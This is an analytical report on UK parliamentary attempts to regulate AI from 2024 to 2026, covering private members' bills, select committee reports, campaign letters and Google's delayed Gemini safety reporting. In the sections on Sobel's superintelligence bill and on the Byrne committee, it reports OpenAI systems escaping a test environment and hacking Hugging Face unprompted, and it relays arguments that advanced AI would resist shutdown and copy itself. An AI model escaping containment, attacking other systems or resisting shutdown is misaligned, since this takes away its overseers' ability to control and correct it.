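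This time the bill was not debated. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) shows only a first reading. The Labour government therefore never had to vote against a bill whose principles the party had welcomed ten months earlier. The bill lapsed when the session ended in spring 2026.

Holmes also raised the subject in other ways, including the questions to Vallance. On 4 June 2026 he opened a short debate on the case for a cross-sector AI bill (Parallel Parliament, 2026). A minister must reply to such a debate, but it does not end in a vote on legislation.

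### Lord Clement-Jones's bill on public authorities

Clement-Jones's bill was narrower. Westminster Brief's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]* describes it as a bill to regulate the algorithms and automated tools that public bodies use to make decisions. A public authority would have had to assess a system's likely effects and meet transparency standards. *AI in the Public Sector*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, adds that the bill provided for an independent service to resolve disputes. This would have given people who thought a council's software had treated them unfairly somewhere to complain, filling one of the gaps Holmes had described. The duties fell on the authority that used a system, so they would have affected frontier developers only indirectly, through public-sector customers asking for more information.

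Clement-Jones introduced the bill on 9 September 2024, and peers gave it a second reading on 13 December. The government had "reservations", according to Computer Weekly's *Lords debate government approach to automated decision-making*. It argued that its own data reforms and the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template that public bodies use to publish details of their algorithms, already covered his concerns. Like Camrose in his answer to Holmes in May, Labour held that existing work made a new law unnecessary. People can learn from the published records that a tool exists, but the standard does not provide an independent body they can appeal to.

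The Conservatives remained unenthusiastic in opposition. In the Lords debate of 7 February 2025, the Earl of Effingham said that his party understood the bill's goals but thought it might be too prescriptive, a complaint Camrose had made at second reading, according to Parallel Parliament. The bill still passed the Lords and received a formal first reading in the Commons, but MPs took it no further and it lapsed when the session ended.

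### Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence

Sobel, the MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, introduced his Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. The campaign group ControlAI wrote it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The bill was part of a wider campaign for similar bans in other countries.

Sobel gave his reasons for the bill in *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, an article he wrote for PoliticsHome before introducing it. He described how OpenAI's systems had escaped a test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, without being told to. He argued that a superintelligent system built with anything like today's methods would resist shutdown and copy itself. Nobody would control it, so it would endanger the country that built it as much as that country's rivals.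 He accepted that a British law might not produce an international agreement on its own, but thought the bill would force the government to face the threat.

ControlAI's published *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a system as superintelligent if it can seriously damage Britain's national security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. A court applying this definition would not have to measure intelligence. But a specialised hacking program might qualify even if it could do nothing else, while a system far better than any human scientist would not qualify if it posed no threat to the authorities.

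Building a superintelligence in Britain, whether intentionally or recklessly, would be a crime, as would deploying or operating one. An individual could go to prison for life, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. The court would have to confiscate the model and would normally order its destruction. Developers could not defend themselves by pointing to intended benefits or to a voluntary code such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The ban would also bind the Crown, so British intelligence agencies could not build a superintelligence either.

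Nobody can easily prove that a system could defeat a state until it has done so, and by then a criminal law is of little use. ControlAI's answer was to control three kinds of "precursor":

- Resources, above all computing power. The home secretary could require large suppliers to record who buys it, how much and for what purpose, and every supplier would have to report a suspected offence.
- Skills that suggest a system is getting close to superintelligence. The text lists hacking, manipulating people into seriously harmful acts, acquiring money and developing dangerous technologies, in each case without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against any material improvement in them.
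- Accelerants, meaning research goals that would bring superintelligence much closer. The text names one, automated AI research, and would ban it outright, with the same penalties as for building a superintelligence.

The precursor rules would affect companies long before anyone built a superintelligence. The Hugging Face attack showed that existing models could already hack into real systems. The bill would not outlaw those models, but a developer in Britain who deliberately made the next one materially better at hacking would risk prosecution. Good programmers find it easier to learn hacking, and the same may be true of models, so the bill required ministers to cover any ability that might carry over into the listed skills. Those abilities could include ordinary programming. The ban on accelerants could also apply to companies that use AI to build their next models, the practice AISI warned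 Burnham about. It would apply where the AI chose the designs or methods and no person had approved them before each main stage.

Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that Sobel told MPs AI promised "vast benefits for science, medicine and the UK's prosperity" and that only superintelligence was different. His bill distinguished the two less clearly. Although it required the home secretary to show Parliament that the precautions went no further than the risk warranted, a cautious home secretary could judge this very differently from an ambitious one.

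The text also needed more work. For instance, the clause on penalties for ignoring the precautions refers to an offence in subsection 13(7), but the offence is in 13(9).

A company about to release a frontier model would have faced a much stricter law under Sobel's bill than under Holmes's, at least if it had trained the model in Britain. Inspectors could have demanded access to the model and tested it without letting the company watch. Sobel's bill did not automatically require a test before every release, but the home secretary could have ordered the company to stop an activity for up to six months if a listed skill was becoming dangerous, even if the company had broken no law. Labour's short bill, as the press described it, was less strict.

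The offences did not cover work done wholly abroad. A company that trained its model in California would have committed no offence by improving the model's hacking skills there, though it could have committed one by operating a superintelligence in Britain. Google DeepMind, headquartered in London, would have been much more exposed than its American rivals. ControlAI tried to make up for this by requiring the government to seek a worldwide ban and to hold a ministerial meeting on the subject at least twice a year.

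Holmes wanted to protect people from the AI that banks, employers and hospitals already use, so his bill placed light duties on every business and put an economy-wide coordinator in charge. Sobel wanted to prevent a system that does not yet exist, so his bill placed heavy duties on AI developers and their suppliers, overseen by the Home Office. A biased loan algorithm would have been a matter for Holmes's Authority but not for Sobel's inspectors. Sobel's bill would have treated a model that could break into government networks as a serious concern, while Holmes's would have treated it like any other AI product. Neither bill would have enacted Labour's manifesto promise of enforceable safety duties for a handful of developers, without a ban, so supporters of that middle course still had no draft legislation to back.

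The government rejected Sobel's bill on the day he introduced it. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government did not consider a ban the "right approach" but was exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. A week later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill, but the government did not change its position, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Later that month, Kanishka Narayan claimed that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence. If that was right, the government accepted the effect of a ban and objected only to legislating for it.

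The Commons timetable listed the bill for second reading on Friday 13 November. It had no government support and had not become law by December.

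## Select committee reports and hearings

Alex Sobel could also press ministers as chair of the Joint Committee on Human Rights. Six days after he introduced his bill to ban superintelligence, the committee's MPs and peers called for an AI law much wider than his bill. Select committees can publish reports without government time or a money resolution. Between February 2024 and November 2026, four of them reported on how Britain should govern AI. The two that reported in 2024 accepted most of the light-touch approach but wanted ministers to run it better. By late 2026, the other two wanted an Act of Parliament and a new regulator.

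### The Lords report on large language models

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, chaired by the Conservative peer Baroness Stowell of Beeston, published *Large language models and generative AI* on 2 February 2024. The committee heard 41 expert witnesses on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, and tried to judge how the technology would develop over the next three years.

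The committee sided with the government on legislation for the time being. It thought an extensive Act aimed only at language models would be a mistake, because the technology was too new and a law might accidentally stifle innovation. It also complained that ministers had become too absorbed in a narrow view of AI safety and were neglecting commercial opportunities.

Yet the same peers recommended mandatory safety tests for "high-risk high-impact" models. Developers would have to share the results with the government. Ministers or regulators would also need clear powers to suspend a release, recall a model from the market, order websites to take it down or make a company follow safety recommendations.

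The peers gave several reasons not to rely on voluntary agreements. OpenAI had sacked its chief executive in November 2023 and reinstated him within days, so a minister who made a deal with one set of executives might soon face another. Britain had no testing agreements with Chinese firms, which were also likely to build very capable models. When the committee asked what would happen if a company released a dangerous model anyway, the minister suggested that the company might break an existing rule. The peers doubted this because no regulator had powers designed for such a case and no safety benchmark had legal standing. The minister conceded that any gaps would be "a piece of evidence" for further regulation.

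AISI would work with companies, regulators and civil society to determine which models needed tests and what counted as a pass. The committee expected this to be difficult. It considered selecting models by their size, computing power, cost or abilities, and found that none of these reliably predicted danger.

The peers' recommendation required a new law, because ministers had no power to suspend a model's release. This was consistent with their advice against legislating, which ruled out only an extensive law. A testing requirement for a few dangerous models could be short. Their proposal resembled the bill that the press later attributed to Labour, but it would also have given the authorities power to keep a model off the market.

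The committee also checked whether the light-touch approach was working and found problems. The 2023 white paper relied on a central team to help regulators coordinate. Eight months after its publication, regulators told the peers that they did not know what this team would look like. The department then put the team's size at 23 staff.

The peers asked ten regulators how many specialists they employed. Ofcom, the communications regulator, had 60 data scientists and machine-learning experts. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which would have to deal with biased algorithms, had no data scientists or AI governance specialists. The committee wanted the main regulators to have standard powers to gather information and audit AI systems, with penalties serious enough to deter companies.

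The committee was even more critical on copyright. Its members thought it unfair that technology companies were profiting from other people's work without permission or payment. They did not want to wait for the courts to settle the law, which a witness from Meta thought would take a decade or more. They said ministers should prepare to resolve the dispute, by legislation if necessary, if the Intellectual Property Office's talks on a voluntary code had not succeeded by spring 2024. They also said rights holders should be able to check what was in the training data. They did not choose between an opt-in and an opt-out, which became the main question in the dispute a year later.

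Donelan (2024), the technology secretary, replied in April and agreed with the peers that language models could change society as much as the internet had. She repeated the government's February position that binding requirements on the leading developers "may be required", but added that the government would not risk holding back innovation by "rushing to legislate".

On copyright, ministers pointed to the licensing deals that AI and creative companies were starting to make on their own, according to Copyright Agency's *UK Government responds to House of Lords report on Gen AI* (2024). Talks on a code had already failed in February, so the committee's condition for preparing legislation had been met before the reply arrived. Writing back on 2 May, Stowell (2024) welcomed the government's progress in other areas but called its work on copyright "inadequate and deteriorating" and accused it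 of avoiding a contentious choice, according to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report*.

Peers did not debate the report in the chamber until 21 November 2024, as Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) records. Labour was in power by then, so Patrick Vallance had to answer for the previous government's policy.

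### The Commons report on AI governance

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* on 28 May 2024, nineteen months after its inquiry began. Parliament dissolved two days later for the general election, as *New report*, a notice from the publishers' trade body PPA, notes. The committee, chaired by the Conservative Greg Clark, therefore addressed its recommendations to the next government.

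In an interim report in August 2023, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee urged ministers to introduce AI legislation in the next session of Parliament. An election was likely in 2024, and the MPs feared that if Britain waited, the European and American approaches would become established and hard to depart from. Ministers introduced no AI bill in that session.

By May 2024 the MPs had scaled back their request, asking that the next government be "ready" to introduce an AI law if regulators' existing powers and developers' voluntary commitments proved insufficient. Ministers would decide whether that was the case.

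Developers had promised to let the AI Safety Institute (AISI) test new models before release, but press reports suggested that it was struggling to get access. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee considered this, if accurate, "a major concern", since AISI could not fulfil its purpose by testing only models already on sale. In a press notice, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, the committee called on the next government to name any developer that had refused access. Naming developers is a much weaker sanction than suspending a release, a power the Lords committee wanted, but ministers could have done it at once and without legislation.

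Clark's committee also wanted the government to finish reviewing which powers regulators lacked, and to let its planned steering committee direct regulators where their remits overlapped. It called the £10 million set aside for regulators "clearly insufficient", even compared with just the leading AI developers' earnings in Britain.

The MPs took a clearer position on copyright than the peers had. They asked the government to broker a settlement based on licensing, in which a company normally agrees terms with the owner before using a work.

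### How seriously the committees took catastrophic risk

The Lords committee defined a catastrophe as more than 1,000 deaths in Britain and tens of billions in financial damage. It thought one unlikely within three years but could not rule it out. It was more troubled that experts had not agreed on any warning signs, and it asked AISI to publish an assessment of how engineering advances might lead to a catastrophe and what to watch for.

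They were much less worried about a threat to humanity. They thought it almost certain that no such threat would appear within three years, and highly likely that none would within ten. They called wider concerns "exaggerated" and did not want them to distract ministers.

Clark's committee gave existential risk slightly more weight. It accepted that this might not be an immediate concern and that most regulation should deal with present harms, but it thought ministers should not ignore the risk.

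Of the two committees, the one more dismissive of the risk of human extinction asked for stronger powers. It argued for compulsory testing because of more limited dangers, such as a model that made cyber-attacks or terrorism easier, and because the government would be unable to respond if one suddenly emerged. Ministers could have accepted this argument without believing that AI might cause human extinction.

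The peers hoped these fears would decline as people understood the technology better. By November 2026, AISI itself was warning Andy Burnham that AI might advance beyond human control.

### Chi Onwurah and the missing bill

After the 2024 election, Labour MP Chi Onwurah became chair of the Commons technology committee, so it was her job to question her own party's ministers about their promised bill.

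The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published the new government's reply to Clark's report on 10 January 2025 as its *1st Special Report* (2025). Ministers agreed that AI-specific legislation was necessary. They said they would shortly publish a consultation on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, according to the Society for Computers & Law's summary, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). Clark's committee had asked only that the government be ready to legislate if the existing approach failed, but Labour had now told Parliament that it would legislate in any case.

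Peter Kyle had promised in November 2024 to introduce an AI bill within a year, and Onwurah had the impression that one was "coming soon". By March 2025 she was no longer sure. Jackson (2025) reported in *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* that, by her account, her committee had raised the lack of a bill with Vallance and asked whether it was a response to criticism of Europe's approach to AI by JD Vance, the American vice-president, and Elon Musk. In February Vance had attacked "excessive regulation" in a speech at an AI summit in Paris.

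Onwurah produced no document or witness to show that the answer to her question was yes. Her asking it in public still mattered, because she belonged to the governing party and had less reason than an opposition MP to embarrass ministers. She had also questioned the science minister directly and had not been reassured.

The department replied that it was "clear in its ambition" to bring forward AI legislation. It was still refining its proposals and would open a consultation "in due course". Ten weeks earlier it had told her committee to expect a consultation shortly. The spokesperson's statement, as Jackson quotes it, did not mention the United States.

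### The human rights inquiry

The Joint Committee on Human Rights began its inquiry in July 2025, when ministers were still promising a consultation that year. According to its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, the committee wanted to find out what regulation might be needed to protect people's rights when companies and public bodies develop and use AI.

Several early witnesses told the committee that the government's "deregulatory" policy would fail to deal with harms that AI can repeat on a very large scale, according to Computer Weekly's *UK's 'deregulatory' AI approach won't protect human rights*. For example, thousands of employers may use the same biased program, which could reject far more job applicants than one prejudiced manager could.

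The promised frontier bill would not have helped much with such cases. On 29 October a witness told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the government had described its scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". The witness expected the law to be too narrow to do anything meaningful about systems such as ChatGPT. Campaigners who wanted safety duties on a few companies could see the narrow scope as a strength, because it made the bill easier to pass, but it also made the bill almost irrelevant to people worried about hiring software or automated benefit decisions.

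In February 2026 regulators warned the committee that new legal powers would not be enough without more money and closer cooperation, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. At least 13 regulators had responsibilities that involved AI, but none dealt only with AI. The evidence showed that the existing system was short of resources, but not that another regulator would solve the problem. A new body would also need a budget, and it would compete with existing regulators for the same specialists.

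Later that month Microsoft, Meta and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave evidence on the same afternoon. The Joint Committee on Human Rights published its report on 14 September. In its announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee argued that British law mostly applies when somebody uses an AI system. It therefore leaves responsibility with the user rather than the designer, as in the government's example of an accountancy firm with a biased recruitment tool. No regulator could test a system before its release or keep it off the market.

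The committee wanted a bill with stricter duties for riskier systems. The bill would ban some uses of AI, after a public consultation on which ones. The committee suggested banning subliminal techniques and the inappropriate use of profiling or biometric data, such as scans of people's faces. Other systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval in advance. Everyone in the supply chain would have to take reasonable steps, depending on their role and the gravity of the risk, to prevent unacceptable harm. Organisations would have to tell people when they used AI in ways that could significantly affect them.

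The committee also wanted stronger rules on automated decisions. Data protection law gives people safeguards when a machine alone makes a decision about them, so an organisation may be tempted to avoid those safeguards by adding a human who approves whatever the machine suggests. The committee thought that merely having such a person should not count as meaningful human involvement.

A single independent body, much stronger than Lord Holmes's AI Authority would have been, would oversee all this. It would be the first point of contact for complaints, and it could write codes of practice, demand transparency and punish companies that broke the rules.

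The committee proposed a far bigger law than the one Labour had promised. In ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, Sophie Sheldon, a lawyer at Simmons & Simmons, said ministers faced a choice between refining the current system and moving towards a framework like the EU AI Act. The committee based its test for prior approval on the risk to human rights rather than the power of the model, so a fairly simple program that ranked job applicants might have needed approval when a much more capable chatbot did not. Sobel's own bill put more emphasis on the power of the model, so within a week he had backed two very different plans for regulating AI.

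He insisted the protections could not wait until people's fears came true. Ministers replied on 20 November without committing to a bill or a new regulator, and set no date for finishing their review of the existing framework.

### Guardrails for growth

On 18 November, two days before that reply, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth*. The committee, chaired by Labour's Liam Byrne, had examined AI's effects on companies and jobs. In July, when it was still called the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, it had questioned Narayan and two other ministers at the last hearing of the inquiry, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026).

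The MPs made an economic case for regulation. They used OECD productivity estimates to calculate that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, according to SCL. They argued that companies, especially small ones, would adopt AI with more confidence with effective safeguards in place, whereas ministers had usually argued that regulation would slow AI down. The £400 billion is the committee's upper estimate of what Britain might gain from AI, not an estimate of what a new law would add.

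People who used to work in the industry had also told the committee that commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial penalties discouraged staff from raising concerns. Developers assured the MPs that they would not release an unsafe model, but each company set its own safety threshold and judged for itself whether its models met it.

The MPs identified ten weaknesses in Britain's safeguards:

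- no definitions of unacceptable harm, and no thresholds for risk
- no statutory power to get access to models
- no independent verification of developers' safety claims
- too little control over training, testing, containment and the use of models inside companies
- no mandatory safety assessment, with independent scrutiny, before a company deploys a high-risk system
- no duty to report incidents and near misses
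- no power to restrict or stop unsafe development and deployment
- too few safeguards for models whose release nobody can reverse
- inadequate rules on liability and redress
- too little protection for whistleblowers

Concern about weak controls on training and testing was relatively new to the debate. In 2024 both committees had concentrated on checks before release. But in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face during a test, and a law that applied only at release would have come too late to prevent it. The MPs therefore wanted safeguards that applied during development.

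The point about irreversible releases concerns models that anyone can download. The Lords committee had wanted the power to order recalls and make websites take a model down. That may work for a model on a company's own servers, but once thousands of people have copies, no order can reliably recover them all, so a regulator would have to intervene before the release.

Byrne's committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament, which would probably begin in 2027. The bill would create a regulator that could:

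- require independent checks of a developer's safety claims
- pause high-risk training and testing
- delay or prohibit deployment
- suspend a service if the company could not control the risks

Suppose a developer claimed that its new model could not help anyone attack a power station. The developer would have to support the claim with evidence and give independent evaluators meaningful access to the model. If the evaluators found the claim was false, the regulator could hold back the release. If the developer later gave the model new abilities or weakened its safeguards, the assessment would start again.

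The regulator would be separate from AISI. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide how much risk the country should accept. AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules. There is a good case for this division. Companies have shared a lot with AISI voluntarily and might become more guarded if its staff could also punish them. The division also keeps technical experts from deciding a political question. But the regulator would need people who understood AISI's evidence well enough to defend it against a company's lawyers, and such people are scarce. Companies might also start to treat a voluntary test as the first stage of an investigation if AISI kept relying on goodwill while the regulator held all the legal powers.

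The MPs also recommended an international convention and asked ministers to publish their objectives for Britain's G20 presidency within three months. But they insisted that seeking an international agreement must not delay safeguards in Britain.

### The recommendations of 2024 and 2026 compared

| Committee | Legislation | Testing and access | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, February 2024 | No extensive law on language models yet | Mandatory tests for high-risk models | Powers to suspend releases and order recalls; stronger existing regulators |
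| House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, May 2024 | Be ready to legislate if the current approach fails | Name developers that refuse AISI early access | Existing regulators, with more money and coordination |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights, September 2026 | A wide AI bill covering the whole supply chain | Prior approval where the risk to human rights is high | One statutory body with power to impose sanctions |
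| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, November 2026 | An AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session | Independent checks and guaranteed access | A regulator separate from AISI that can pause training and block deployment |

The committees changed their views on legislation considerably over two and a half years, but changed their views on testing much less. In February 2024, the Lords committee had already asked for compulsory tests and a power to stop releases, though its members still thought an extensive law premature.

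The two committees of 2026 wanted different regulators. Sobel's would have overseen AI across society, while Byrne's would have concentrated on high-risk systems and the companies that develop them. A government could combine the two, but one reluctant to legislate could also point out that Parliament's committees had not agreed on a design.

### How ministers agreed without legislating

Ministers seldom told a committee that it was wrong about the risks. In 2024 the Lords committee also warned the government not to delay domestic action while it sought international agreement. Donelan agreed, and wrote that this was why the government had already empowered existing regulators to deal with AI. She treated the current policy as the action the peers wanted, so she could accept the recommendation without changing it.

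Labour conceded more in January 2025, when it agreed that a law was necessary. Its next step was a consultation, which ministers could begin when they chose. Because the government had already accepted the case for a law, Onwurah's committee could only keep asking when the consultation would start.

A second report from the Lords committee, on AI and copyright, drew a more productive response. In March 2026 the peers argued that the problem was widespread unlicensed copying and the lack of transparency around it, not outdated copyright law, according to SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report* (2026). In May the government confirmed that it no longer preferred a broad copyright exception with an opt-out. Baroness Keeley, the committee's new chair, welcomed this in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Committee publishes Government response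 to AI and copyright report* (2026).

However, ministers had no current plans to amend copyright law, according to *Report on AI, Copyright, and the Creative Industries*, a summary by the law firm Berry Smith. Slaughter and May's *UK government responds to House of Lords report on copyright and AI* found that ministers had largely repeated what they said in March. The committee was probably not the only reason they abandoned the opt-out, since the creative industries had fought it for more than a year. Dropping it was also an easy concession for a government that did not want to legislate, because only introducing the opt-out required a new law.

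Burnham's response to Byrne's committee followed a similar pattern. On 30 November he proposed principles to the Liaison Committee, including prompt incident reporting and independent checks on developers, which both addressed weaknesses Byrne's committee had listed. But he still put international agreement first, an approach Byrne's committee had warned against twelve days earlier and Donelan had disavowed in 2024. His government's formal reply to *Guardrails for growth* was not due until January 2027.

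## Open letters and campaigns on AI safety

Two campaign groups, PauseAI UK and ControlAI, asked MPs and peers to sign open letters, which they could do without sitting on a committee. PauseAI UK used its signatures to accuse Google of breaking a safety promise. ControlAI used its signatures first to press ministers for the binding regulation promised in Labour's manifesto, and later to call for a ban on superintelligence. The letters did not commit the government to anything, but signing them required no parliamentary time or minister's consent, so campaigners could collect dozens of signatures while Lord Holmes waited for a debate on his second bill.

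### What the companies promised in Seoul

PauseAI UK based its case on the wording of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) confirms that the summit took place on 21 and 22 May, although some news reports place it in February 2024.

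Sixteen companies signed at first, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu. The text, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs and a separate list of good practices. The argument over Google turned on four promises:

- to assess a model's risks at every stage, "including before deploying that model or system", and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" (paragraph I)
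- to be open with the public about how they were carrying out their promises, unless this would increase risk or give away too much commercially sensitive information (paragraph VII)
- to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing the risks (paragraph VIII)
- to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do (the list of good practices)

The text's only deadline required each company to publish a framework for managing severe risks by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The text sets no deadline for reporting on an individual model and does not define "deploying". It does define a company's "home government" as that of the country where the company has its headquarters. For Google that is the United States, although Google DeepMind, the division that develops its Gemini models, has its headquarters in London.

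### The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model, without a safety report |
| After 25 March | AISI receives the model |
| 2 April | Google tells reporters that a safety report is "forthcoming" |
| 16 April | Google publishes a short model card |
| 28 April | Google adds a 17-page document on specific safety tests |
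| Late June | Google appears to publish a longer report |
| 29 August | PauseAI UK releases its letter |

A model card is a document in which a developer describes a model, its limits and its safety tests. Google published its first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days after releasing the model. TIME reported that the card was eight pages long and Fortune that it was six, but both found little in it about safety. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American think tank, called the documentation "meager" and saw it as a sign of a race to the bottom.

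Google said in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that it publishes one detailed technical report for each family of models, and that the next would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available. It would also publish separate reports on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals, with one "coming soon". So Google planned to let people use a model before people could read the full report.

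The document of 28 April contained the most important results. Google had found the model significantly better in several risky areas, including hacking, though not yet dangerous. By then the public had been using the model for almost five weeks. Google also mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not name them.

### The letter to Demis Hassabis

PauseAI UK, an activist group, addressed its letter to Sir Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Volunteers had emailed their MPs asking them to sign. The letter had 60 signatories at its release, including Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary, and Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher who campaigns on digital rights.

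PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now has 63 signatories, of whom only 14 were MPs. Another 22, including two bishops, sat in the Lords, and 27 belonged to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, whose members cannot vote on bills at Westminster. News reports called the signatories British lawmakers or parliamentarians, which suggests that they sat at Westminster.

The group accused Google of a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments and made three requests. It wanted Google to:

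- define deployment as the point at which the public can use a model
- publish a timeline for the safety reports on all its future models
- name the government agencies and independent testers involved in each release, and say when they did their tests

The signatories' requests were modest. They did not ask Google to delay a model, or even to let AISI test it first, and they asked nothing of ministers. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, went further in an interview with TIME, saying voluntary commitments were "just not working" and it was time for "real regulation".

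### Did Google break its promise?

Google denied this and told TIME that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that its models went through rigorous safety checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers".

The companies never promised to report by a particular date, which weakens the complaint about lateness. Google did publish a model card after 22 days and test results after 34. The Seoul text does not require companies to publish safety information when they release a product, although most people would expect it then, since that is when they decide whether to use the product.

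Google had made a more specific promise at the White House in July 2023. It agreed to publish a report for every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art, covering safety evaluations, the model's limitations and the results of adversarial tests. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, thought this almost certainly applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The White House pledge fits the complaint better than the Seoul one, but British politicians had less standing to complain about it because Google had made it to the American government.

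Google said in April that it had run its own tests before release, and PauseAI UK produced no evidence that the company had failed to assess the risks.

The charge under paragraph VIII is much stronger. In April reporters asked Google whether AISI or its American counterpart had evaluated the model, and according to Nolan and Kahn the company's statement did not address the question. The document of 28 April did not answer it either. In August, when TIME asked about the letter, Google said for the first time that it had shared the model with AISI and with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. A company that signed in Seoul has to explain whether it has involved any government in its tests, even though it does not have to involve one. The exception for commercially sensitive information covers the first six paragraphs, so it did not excuse Google's silence.

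Google's refusal to answer a direct question for almost five months is hard to reconcile with its promise to explain how it works with outsiders. Google could reply that paragraph VIII calls for a general account of that work, not a list of testers for each model, and the wording allows that reading.

Google also told TIME that AISI had received the model only after its release, although Google had described AISI's checks as part of its "development process", which suggested that they took place before launch. Google had given AISI earlier generations of Gemini to evaluate. The late handover did not clearly break the Seoul commitments, which call for outside evaluations only "as appropriate" and, where they mention governments, give priority to a company's home government. But it was a serious problem for British policy, which relied on companies giving AISI early access. At the Bletchley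 summit in November 2023, four leading developers had agreed to tests before release. By the following April, three of them had not yet provided the promised access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

Google also defended the March release as "experimental". Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, said that the company released such models in a limited way, collected feedback and published a model card with the finished version. But days before she spoke, Google had opened the model to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions. Her explanation would be reasonable for a trial with a few thousand volunteers, but if a company can avoid its deployment promises by calling a worldwide release an experiment, those promises mean very little. The Bishop of Oxford, who signed the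 letter, compared Google to a carmaker that asks drivers to report back when the brakes fail.

Some other companies disclosed even less. By late August, xAI had not published a safety report for Grok 4, released in July. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a report on its Deep Research tool, the same time Google took to publish its card. It published no report for GPT-4.1, which it said was "not a frontier model". Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025). Miller said that PauseAI UK was worried about these cases too, and had picked Google because it was nearby.

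Singling out Google was somewhat unfair, but comparing it with other signatories does not help Google's case or the government's. If several signatories were slow, brief or silent within about a year of the summit, the problem was the pledge as well as Google. In August 2025 the parliamentarians and Google disagreed about whether a public experiment counted as deployment under the pledge, and nobody had the job of settling the dispute. Under a statute, a regulator could have ruled on the question and a court could have reviewed the ruling.

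### What Google changed

Google granted none of the three requests in its reply. But its timing improved with its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page gives the same date for the model's card, and Willison (2025) linked to the card that day in *418 posts tagged “google”* on his weblog.

The letter may have contributed to this, but journalists and researchers had been criticising Google over the same point since March, when Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* called the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro one of the most irresponsible in recent memory. Publishing one model card on time also did not provide the timeline for all future models that PauseAI UK had requested, so later cards could still be late.

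### How ControlAI recruited MPs and peers

ControlAI took its campaign to politicians in person. Andrea Miotti founded and runs the group, and its backers include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Leticia García Martínez, who leads its work in Parliament, describes the method in two articles. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) reports that she had briefed more than 70 politicians by mid-May 2025. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that she had held 140 introductory briefings by February 2026. MPs made up 42% of the total, peers 35% and members of the devolved legislatures 22%.

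ControlAI started with no contacts in Parliament. Two of its staff usually met a politician, explained why they thought superintelligent AI might cause human extinction, and asked for a signature on a short public statement. The first ten or so signatures were the hardest to get, because early supporters could not point to colleagues who had already signed. After 40 or 50 signatures, supporters began introducing the group to other politicians, and more constituents wrote to their MPs.

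ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* gained signatures even though several MPs and parliamentary staff had warned that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". Its wording probably helped. The first sentence reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company bosses have called extinction risk a global priority. Because this describes what other people have said, someone can sign it without sharing their fear. The statement then praises specialised AI for science and medicine, and warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". In the last sentence, signatories say Britain can get the benefits of AI and limit the risks by "delivering on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

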